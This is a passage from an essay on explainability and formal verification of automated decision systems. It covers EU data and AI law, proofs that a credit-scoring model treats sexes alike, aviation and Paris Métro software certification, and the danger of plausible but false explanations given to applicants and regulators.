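The GDPR may change too. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for amending it. Talks with the European Parliament would start once its members had settled their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing GDPR still applied. An early proposal would have weakened Article 22, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped that change.

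### What a proof could show a regulator

A regulator asks different questions from a rejected customer. The expert in CK's case gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might go into such a score. An authority might want to know whether the agency treats men and women alike. If f is the scoring model and x stands for everything about an applicant except sex, the requirement could be

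f(x, female) = f(x, male) for every possible x.

For a small enough model, a verifier could prove this or find an applicant for whom it fails. A proof would give the authority a guarantee about every possible applicant, including those who never complain, which it couldn't get from any number of individual explanations. The authority wouldn't have to read the proof if it had good reason to trust the verifier. CK would learn from the same proof that her sex hadn't affected her score directly, but not what had. Even from a perfect explanation of CK's score, the authority would learn very little about how the agency scores everyone else.

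The authority would still have to decide whether this was the right requirement. The formula doesn't cover information correlated with sex, such as a career break, so a model could pass the check and still use that information to treat women worse. The authority would also need to know that the model it had examined was the one the agency used. Cryptographic certificates like FlashProve's, which link a reply to a particular model, might one day help with that, and might even let an agency demonstrate a property of its model without disclosing the weights.

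The amended AI Act leaves room for such evidence. For some AI systems built on general-purpose models, it allows the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, to order companies to provide access to their systems and explanations of them, and to appoint outside experts to help. An explanation for an expert with a computer needn't be readable by the public. Companies can also show compliance by following harmonised standards. The writers of those standards could accept machine-checked proofs for requirements that can be stated precisely, but hardly any such proofs would be available for large language models.

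### How aircraft and trains get approval

Aviation authorities already approve software that passengers couldn't follow. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, the developer classifies each program by the harm its failure could do. If a failure could cause a crash, the developer has to meet 71 objectives, some of them checked by people who didn't write the software. The developer must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some of these tests with formal proofs, but they must justify the method and its assumptions and still run some tests on the actual hardware.

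Authorities rely on this evidence partly because sampling is impractical for confirming the level of safety they want. They expect a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion flight hours, and a single computer would have to run for about 114,000 years to log that many. DO-178C doesn't assign software a failure probability, so an estimate of the kind ARC hopes to produce would, if it worked, give aviation a number it has lacked.

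Engineers used the B method to develop the safety-critical software for the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. They turned a formal specification into a program step by step and proved that each step preserved the specification, which took nearly 28,000 proofs. Passengers board the trains without having read any of these proofs, and nobody thinks this denies them an explanation they are owed.

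People who want machine-checked AI can take some encouragement from this, but the comparison makes neural networks look easier to understand than they are. On line 14, people wrote the specification and designed the program, so specialists could follow both even if they left thousands of proofs to a computer. A trained network has no line of code that someone wrote to meet a particular requirement. Its developers would need another way to connect the network to its requirements, and a proof about overall behaviour would do this only for the behaviour it covers.

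Certification also depends on people getting the requirements right. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a program repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one sensor gave false readings. The program was largely doing what its requirements called for, so proving that it met them wouldn't have prevented the crashes. Investigators needed an explanation they could follow to find out what to change.

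Europe is now combining the two traditions. The amending regulation requires the European Commission to take account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, when it adopts aviation rules for AI safety components. A proof could support the approval of such a component, but pilots or controllers would still need to know when not to rely on the component.

### Readable and wrong

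Companies could respond to all this by producing explanations that sound good. A language model can write a courteous paragraph about why a bank refused a loan, whether or not the paragraph has anything to do with the scoring system. A paragraph unrelated to the scoring system does not meet the legal requirement, because the Court required an explanation of what was "actually applied". It held that if the agency's real profile of CK differed from the result it had given her, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

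The made-up scoring formula shows why this matters to the applicant. Suppose the agency tells her that it refused her because of the missed payment. She proves that she paid on time, the agency corrects its records, and she applies again. She now has 46 points, and the agency refuses her again. She understood the first explanation perfectly, but it led her to dispute the missed payment when correcting that alone couldn't have changed the outcome.

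A false explanation is also useless as assurance to the public. If a company tells a regulator that its model ignores postcodes when it relies on them, the regulator will approve the model based on a false description, and the model will go on using postcodes to make decisions about people.

A legally adequate explanation still doesn't have to be complete. The Court asked for a concise one, which necessarily leaves things out, and Fleisher is right that a simplified account can help people understand. The agency may omit factors that made no difference to CK, but it must not name a reason that played no part or suggest that correcting one fact would have been enough when it wouldn't have been.

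CK can't tell a true short explanation from a false one, because she sees only her own data and result. A checker could help her, even though she would never read its output. Merry and colleagues divide an explanation into a readable claim and evidence that only specialists need to follow, which suits her case well. The agency would give her the claim, and the authority would check it against the model the agency actually used.
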